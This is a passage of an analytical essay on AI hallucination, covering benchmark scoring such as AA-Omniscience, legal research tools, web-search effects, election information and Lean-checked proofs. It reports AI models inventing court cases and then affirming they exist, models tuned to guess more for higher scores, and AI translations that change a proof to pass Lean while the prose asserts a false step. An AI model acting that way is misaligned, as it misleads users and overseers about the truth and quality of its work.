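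People also rarely state a scoring rule when they ask a chatbot something. A patient who asks about mixing two medicines doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model has to infer the stakes. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary tests without stated rules are more realistic in this respect. Their scoring also doesn't account for replies such as "I would guess 1837", which can be more useful than a flat assertion or a refusal.

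### A public test with a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), also argues that grading without penalizing wrong answers encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question.

The original test had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that a program wrote the questions from reliable sources and people only had to review them. Adding questions as models improve therefore takes fairly little work.

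Models answer from memory, without searching the web. Artificial Analysis argues that memory matters even for a model that can search, because choosing what to search for depends on it. If a programmer asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then publishes three main figures:

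- **Accuracy** is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The net score** is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to a penalty of 1.
- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 70% of those questions and abstained or answered partially on the rest. It is easy to misread this as meaning that 70% of all the model's answers are false.

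The rate can also rise because a model has learned something. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40, has a hallucination rate of 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, although it makes no more errors. A very low rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A program that always abstained would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero.

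In October 2026 the company revised the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy for models and 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

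A developer could cheat by training a model on the published questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the net scores of 86 models on the new public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and the average difference was only 0.2 points. Large-scale cheating would probably have produced a bigger gap.

When the test first appeared, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, and the best had a net score only slightly above zero. On the harder 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

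### Similar scores from very different models

Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The table also includes Carbon for comparison. Argon's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate come from a vendor's compilation of the results. The rest are Artificial Analysis' own figures or are calculated from them.

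| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 70% | 46 |

Fable's hallucination rate is more than fifteen times Argon's. Across all questions, Fable gives about ten times as many wrong answers. Yet the two models have nearly the same net score, because Fable gives about 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong answers per hundred questions. When Fable answers, it is right about 75% of the time, compared with about 96% for Argon.

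A different penalty would separate their scores. With no penalty, Fable wins by 68 to 48. With a penalty of 3, Argon scores 48 − 3 × 2 = 42 and Fable scores 68 − 3 × 22 = 2. A journalist who checks every fact before printing it might find Fable more useful, but someone who can't check the answers would be safer with Argon.

Fable attempted 93.4% of the questions on the original version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some answers credited to Fable models come from a different model, because Anthropic's system diverts requests that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, another Claude model answered about 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, which is too few to explain the gap between Fable and Argon.

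### Rates that change from one release to the next

If hallucination rates came mainly from what all language models have in common, they should change slowly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both results predate the October revision, so a change in the questions can't explain the fall.

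Google's models changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the original leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 88%. Argon's 4% and Carbon's 11% come from the revised test, so we can't measure the improvement exactly. But removing easy questions mostly removes correct answers, which don't count towards the hallucination rate, so the revision probably explains little of the drop.

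The hallucination rate can also go up. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's main measure, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it answered more often when uncertain and that its hallucination rate rose to 50%. A developer can improve a model's net score while making it more willing to guess, because with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, any guess that is more likely right than wrong raises the expected score.

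Other measures give very different figures for the same model. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The same revision lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Both Astra figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured. A hallucination rate means little unless we know which questions the model was asked and how the percentage was calculated.

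### Does the spread rule out a floor?

The differences between models are hard to reconcile with a high floor that all language models share. Fable, Argon and Carbon are the same broad kind of model, and the philosophical arguments for premise 1 apply equally to all three. If a lack of understanding forced every such model to answer at least a tenth of these questions wrongly, Argon's figure could not be about 2%. The statistical floor for rarely mentioned facts doesn't rule out such a low figure, because it doesn't apply to a model that abstains.

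Fable answers many more questions correctly than Argon does, but Argon abstains far more often when it would otherwise be wrong. A defender of premise 2 might reply that Argon understands more. If understanding is competence at answering questions, though, the results suggest that Fable understands more. If abstaining in those cases also counts as a kind of understanding, then it is a kind that developers can evidently give a model.

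The results don't rule out a small rate of wrong answers that can't be eliminated. Argon's rate is still 2%, and a test of 3,000 questions can't show whether further work would reduce it to zero or only to 1%. The models closest to zero may be there because they have little knowledge and abstain on nearly every question.

Argon's low rate also has a drawback, because the model leaves about half of the questions without a full, correct answer. It gives 20 fewer correct answers per hundred than Fable, and if every reduction in hallucination meant losing this many correct answers, the engineering view would be hard to defend. However, GPT-6 Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor without becoming less accurate, and Carbon gives about 11 more correct answers per hundred than Argon and only about 3 more wrong ones. The number of correct answers a developer has to give up therefore differs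 from model to model.

Short factual questions are also the easiest place to abstain, because each has one answer and a model that doesn't know it can simply say "I don't know". A model writing a long report has to make the same decision about every date, name and figure, often in the middle of a sentence. If 2% of the claims in such reports were false and the errors were independent, only about 36% of reports with fifty claims would be free of errors. Models may also learn to be cautious only when they recognise a quiz question, which neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience can detect.

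The incentives have started to change, at least on this leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues complained that tests of hallucination rarely count towards the headline rankings that developers care about. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination another 5%. The reward for caution is still modest, and a better marking scheme can only teach a model when not to answer. Users still have to look elsewhere for answers to the half of the questions that Argon can't fully answer from memory.

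## Looking things up: an invented anecdote and legal research tools

In October 2023 the philosopher Sarah Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT replied that it happened in the summer of 1992, at a local event or garden party. In its account, Major stepped too close to the edge, photographers captured the scene, and he came out soaked but smiling. When Fisher gave ChatGPT the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no documented incident of this kind and that she might be misremembering.

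A system that checked its draft against outside sources before showing it to anyone might have caught the invented story. When a question does have an answer, such a system could also find it. The engineering view implies that looking things up should make language models much more reliable, whereas "ChatGPT is bullshit" predicted that it would help little.

### Checks before and after writing

Fisher agrees that language models can bullshit but doubts that the definition of soft bullshit fits them, because that definition requires a speaker. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and a model without intentions may likewise not be saying anything. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by how a system works. A system does it when it answers a request for facts with a statement "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity".

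Fisher proposes checks at two points. An early check happens before the model writes its answer. If the system detects that the user wants facts, it might show a warning, list some links or pass the question to another program rather than rely on word prediction alone. For example, ChatGPT had a plug-in for Wolfram|Alpha, a program that can work out the distance between two cities from their coordinates. A late check compares the model's answer with online sources before the user sees it. The system can then remove a doubtful statement or add a warning to it.

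Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but need not. The two answers about the pond are weak evidence for this. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers but left the cause open. With only one reply from each month, the difference could be due to chance, or OpenAI may have trained the model to decline such questions. In that case, the November answer would be accurate but still count as mindless bullshitting, because nothing checked it.

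Conversely, Fisher accepts that a system that checks its statements against poor sources has stopped bullshitting, even if many of the statements are false. So, like the Glasgow philosophers' definition, this one doesn't determine an error rate. Its advantage is that engineers can build the missing procedure and measure how well it works.

### Does a database only make a model more convincing?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater considered two ways of connecting a model to a database. Developers can train the model on the database, which makes its text more like the contents but doesn't ensure that it reproduces them correctly. Or the model can search the database while answering. It then has to turn the user's question into a query and the results into an answer. It does both by predicting words, so it may write the wrong query or misinterpret the results. They cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 often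 struggled to put problems into a form that Wolfram|Alpha could use. They conclude that models use databases to make their responses more convincing and are not really trying to pass on the information.

They are right that models write bad queries and misread results. But we can't infer how many queries are bad from the fact that a model writes them by predicting words. If someone asks how far Paris is from Rome and the model sends Wolfram|Alpha the names of both cities, the query is good however the model produced it.

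The claim about convincingness is harder to test, because the true answer is usually also convincing. Citations are an exception, because a link to a real document makes a statement look well supported whether or not the document supports it. If a program's only goal were to convince, either kind of document would do, but a lawyer needs one that supports the statement.

### Invented cases and misused cases

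In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight. In 2023 his lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel called them "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations", and imposed a $5,000 fine. According to his opinion, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that the case existed and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main databases of American law.

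Reporters have since documented many similar incidents. These incidents show that the problem is real, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many legal documents lawyers have written with a chatbot's help and checked properly.

Retrieval should prevent this kind of mistake, since a system that links only to documents in its database can't link to a case that doesn't exist. The companies behind the two databases soon sold research tools that work this way, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these promises in the spring of 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024).

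They prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't select questions after seeing the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for instance because courts in different regions disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two tools owned by Thomson Reuters (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 without a database.

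They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They called it incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main points. People graded every response. When another grader assessed 48 of the responses without seeing the original grades, the grades matched 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
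|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, though the comparison may overstate their advantage, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate because it failed to properly answer many questions. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of the answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with roughly 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters tools. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for mistakes.

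Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision, to support the opposite of what the Court had held. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a real case that another judge had decided. The advertisement was true of that answer in the narrow sense that the link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer can catch an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

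### Where retrieval goes wrong

The legal tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answers and work out what had probably gone wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
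|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread a source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A search can fail because the question doesn't contain the right words. When asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence. To search well, the tool first had to identify the relevant area of law.

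A source may also be genuine and relevant but no longer valid. Lexis+ AI described a rule from an older case as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may add citations after writing the text and leave out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the lawyer sees the false statement without the citation that would have revealed the problem.

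A tool can misread a source even when its search succeeds. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' rights to the digital goods they created in the online game Second Life. In the passage it cited, the court was describing what the game's owner had announced.

Most of these results don't fit well with the idea of a program designed only to convince, although that would explain a real citation attached to an unsupported claim. Lexis+ AI failed most often at finding documents and Westlaw's tool at reading them, and a general indifference to truth wouldn't explain this difference. The tools were also most accurate on the questions with false assumptions, where Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the user even though agreeing would have been an easy way to sound helpful.

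These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis had already released a new version of its tool before the June edition of the paper came out. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they warn against treating the results as the error rate in everyday legal work.

### The same models with and without web search

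*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a fairer test of what retrieval adds, because it puts the same questions to the same model with and without retrieval. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and most of the legal ones come from the test of legal research tools. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge then looks up the sources.

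The table shows the percentage of claims that failed the check. For programming, it shows the percentage of whole responses that used a package, function or installation command that doesn't exist.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
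| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

Search cut Claude's hallucination rate by about two-thirds on research papers and medical guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that better inputs would bring "limited if any success". The forecast fits the law results better, since GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly with search. Claude's rate also rose slightly on programming. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but the results show that web access doesn't automatically reduce errors.

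Fan and colleagues also separated two kinds of failure in citations of research papers. In a reference failure, the cited paper doesn't exist or its details are wrong. In a content failure, the paper doesn't support the claim.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
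| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures, the kind of mistake that embarrassed the lawyers in *Mata*. Content failures fell less, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. They could find a paper but had to describe its details without reading it. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between them. Engineers can give a model a way to open PDFs, and a model that has seen only an abstract can say so.

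The rates look alarming partly because the benchmark fails a true claim if the cited source doesn't support it, so they are not shares of false statements. Without search, the model also has to cite sources from memory, which few people could do. Claude's 33% on law is a share of claims, so it can't be compared with the 33% for Westlaw's tool, which was a share of whole answers. If a third of claims failed independently, about 87% of answers with five claims would contain at least one failure.

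Results are very different on easier questions. Fan and colleagues cite a 95.1% score for GPT-5 with web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without search, the same model got about half of them right. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves little room for improvement. Retrieval works best when a question has one short answer that some page states directly, and less well when the model has to combine several documents or report the details of one.

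In a conversation, a model's input includes its own earlier answers as well as the documents, so it can repeat earlier errors. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in models' first answers appeared again later in the conversation. A system could reduce this by checking each answer before the conversation continues.

In a separate test without long answers, models abstained more readily when asked about invented artworks and papers than when asked about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text, enough to encourage a guess but too few to make it reliable. Search is most useful for questions about such items, provided that the model recognises that it needs to search. Both models in the tables have since had several successors, so their rates describe early 2026 and don't set a limit for later models.

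### When the source is the problem

A system can also search well, read accurately and still mislead people because the page it found is wrong. This can happen with voting rules, because deadlines change and old pages stay online. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States. The test covered seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type.

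In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated on some stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner reports error rates of about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If the sample had the same number of answers from each product, the other four averaged about 7%.

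According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through the ordinary website. If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, the systems around a model can change its error rate a great deal, as the engineering view would lead us to expect.

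Some of these errors come from the chatbot's sources, so they aren't hallucinations in the sense of something the model made up. A chatbot that repeats last year's deadline from last year's web page has reported its source correctly. The remedy is to choose better sources, which chatbots often fail to do. In a study of nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026, States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

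Making the choice in advance can improve it. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would display information from Democracy Works, an outside partner, when Americans asked about polling places or registration. This is close to Fisher's early check, because the system recognises a type of factual question and takes the information from a chosen source. It works only for questions that someone anticipated, but those about where and when to vote are easy to anticipate.

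Some unreliable sources are deliberately misleading, such as the networks of pro-Kremlin websites that publish large numbers of articles, which a search may then retrieve. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots handled false narratives better than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Unreliable pages therefore mislead some systems that search the web more than others.

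Declining to answer can hurt users here too, because a voter who gets no answer isn't misled but still doesn't know when to vote. The products refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Can one language model check another?

In practice, another language model often does Fisher's late check, which looks circular. If a model can't assess truth because it only predicts words, a second language model seems no better able to.

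"Assess" is ambiguous in the same way as "understand". If assessing a statement requires consciously understanding it, a second model may be as incapable of it as the first. But Fisher asks only whether available information that would confirm or refute a statement affects the system's output. A language model can meet that condition if its verdicts depend on the evidence, and researchers can measure whether they do.

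The judge in HalluHard is a language model with a search tool. It takes one claim at a time, looks for the cited source, opens the page or PDF, and decides whether the source exists and supports the claim. Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge matched the students' agreed verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. The sample is small, but on this task the judge was nearly as reliable as a second careful reader.

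Even an imperfect checker could remove many errors. Suppose 30 of every 100 claims are unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies 88% of each kind, supported and unsupported. If the system deletes every claim the checker rejects, about 62 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones remain. The share of unsupported claims falls from 30% to about 6%, but the system also deletes about 8 supported claims. The real gain could be smaller, because the checker may make mistakes on the same passages as the model that wrote the answer.

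The lawyer in *Mata* also used ChatGPT as a checker when he asked it whether the case was real. That check failed because ChatGPT had no document to compare the case with. Fisher mentions the work of Farquhar and colleagues as a step towards late checks and describes it as a comparison with reference texts. But their method, semantic entropy, compares a model's answers only with one another. Checking against a document is closer to assessing truth because the document can contradict the model.

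A checker still passes along any errors in the document it relies on. If it found last year's web page, it would approve last year's voting deadline. In law, it would also have to account for which courts' decisions bind which other courts, and Magesh and colleagues considered automatic self-checks unsuitable for their study for similar reasons. A simple program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, but no such program can verify a claim about what a court meant, so a lawyer who wants to rely on a case still has to read it.

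## Long proofs checked by computer

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a program that writes one word at a time is bound to go wrong if it writes long enough. Mathematical proofs are a good test of this claim because they can be long and a single wrong step can invalidate them. In 2026, language models produced proofs that run to millions of lines, and other programs checked every step.

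### LeCun's formula

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard's mathematics department, supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The whole answer is correct only if all *n* of its tokens stay inside, so

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose that *e* is 0.001. An answer of 100 tokens then has about a 90% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance. For 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, the chance is about 0.005%.

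LeCun concluded that models of this kind "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they were not good for. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still presenting the argument in September 2025.

LeCun also thinks that language models don't know how the world works, but his formula doesn't depend on that. It applies equally to a person who understands every word she writes, if she occasionally makes a mistake and never revises. The formula also doesn't set a minimum error rate for answers of a given length. If engineers reduced *e* from 0.001 to 0.00001, the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer would rise from 0.005% to about 90%. The formula implies only that for any fixed *e* above zero, long enough answers will almost always contain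 an error.

### Independent errors and no corrections

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If a model makes errors on 1% of tokens in a tenth of its answers and none in the rest, its average error rate is still 0.1%, but about 90% of its 10,000-token answers are flawless. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster because a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while grammar and context largely determine the others. If only 100 of the 10,000 tokens had a 0.1% risk of error and the rest had none, the answer would again have about a 90% chance of being correct.

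Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a model whose mistakes stay in the text and mislead it later. In this account, the risk of an error at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)<sup>*t* − 1</sup>, where *q* is the risk at the first step and *c* measures how much earlier errors matter. If *c* is 0.001, the risk at the thousandth step is 2.7 times the risk at the first. The paper offers this formula as an intuition and doesn't estimate *c* from data.

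The formula also assumes that the model never corrects an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which develops a more formal version of the argument, explicitly assumes that later tokens don't undo earlier mistakes. But a model that writes "17 × 6 = 112" can write "no, 102" on the next line. LeCun could answer that this model never left the set of correct answers, because a correct ending was still possible. In that case *e* counts only the mistakes that the model fails to correct. We can't estimate that number from how often the model makes mistakes, and it might be very small.

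A checker makes repairs much easier because it identifies which steps the system should try again. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, therefore suggests comparing models that use a checker with models that don't. LeCun told Lex Fridman that existing systems can generate many answers and select the best, but he called this "incredibly wasteful". He was objecting to the inefficiency of checking, which doesn't imply that checking fails.

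### Seventeen million lines

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and it accepts a step only if it follows by those rules from the axioms or from something already proved. If a proof replaces −(*a* − *b*) with −*a* − *b*, the kernel rejects it, however convincing the surrounding argument is.

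Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. If we count each line as one step and set *e* at a generously low one in a million, LeCun's formula gives the proof about one chance in 24 million of being free of errors, yet it is correct.

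The formula is algebraically correct, but it assumes that errors are never corrected, which isn't true here. When Lean rejects a line, the system can rewrite it, and the finished proof contains only lines that passed. LeCun might say that a model connected to Lean is the major redesign he asked for. If so, his argument applies only when a model writes without any outside check.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, on four grounds:

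1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some of them written by outsiders in different programming languages.

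*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the Lean kernel checked all 175,187 files of the proof and rejected nothing.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it but accept a short proof that it is false, which a careless reader could mistake for a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

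An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are some of these building blocks. The strongest evidence so far that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

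AI systems often write a proof both in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, and the two versions can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument to get Lean to accept it. The theorem is still true if its formal statement is right, but the prose may present a false step as fact, which is a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

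Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. Like the diagonal argument, this result rules out a method that works for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often translations go wrong.

### The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. LeCun describes this kind of compounding, in which one early mistake invalidates everything built on it.

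About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence that checking helps, because all three withdrawals came from a single error, and an error placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of falling in a paper without code. A better reason to trust the code is that Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, including those that depend on a wrong sign.

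Even so, the Lean code that comes with a paper may not check its main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Three withdrawals in a day also don't give an error rate for the 722 papers, because they include only the errors found by then.

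### The arithmetic of trying again

A model doesn't need to be right often if a perfect checker examines its work. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, that the attempts are independent, and that the checker accepts all correct proofs and no others. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the system finds a proof 99.3% of the time. In the remaining cases it reports that it found nothing, so it never presents a false proof.

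This argument, like LeCun's, assumes independence, but here the assumption supports the engineers' case. If the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem are no better than one.

The checker's errors matter even more. Suppose it still accepts every correct attempt but also accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 1,000 are correct and pass, and about 99 of the 99,000 wrong ones pass too. About 9% of the accepted results are therefore wrong. This share is higher for harder problems, because there are more wrong attempts for every correct one.

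| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Making more attempts doesn't reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong, because accepted errors increase along with accepted proofs. A second checker reduces it if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each checker accepts 0.1% of wrong attempts, one wrong attempt in a million gets past both. If 1% of attempts are correct, about one accepted result in 10,000 is then wrong.

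But two real checkers can accept the same invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the disproof exploited both. He and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel's bug, and the bug in nanoda had already been fixed.

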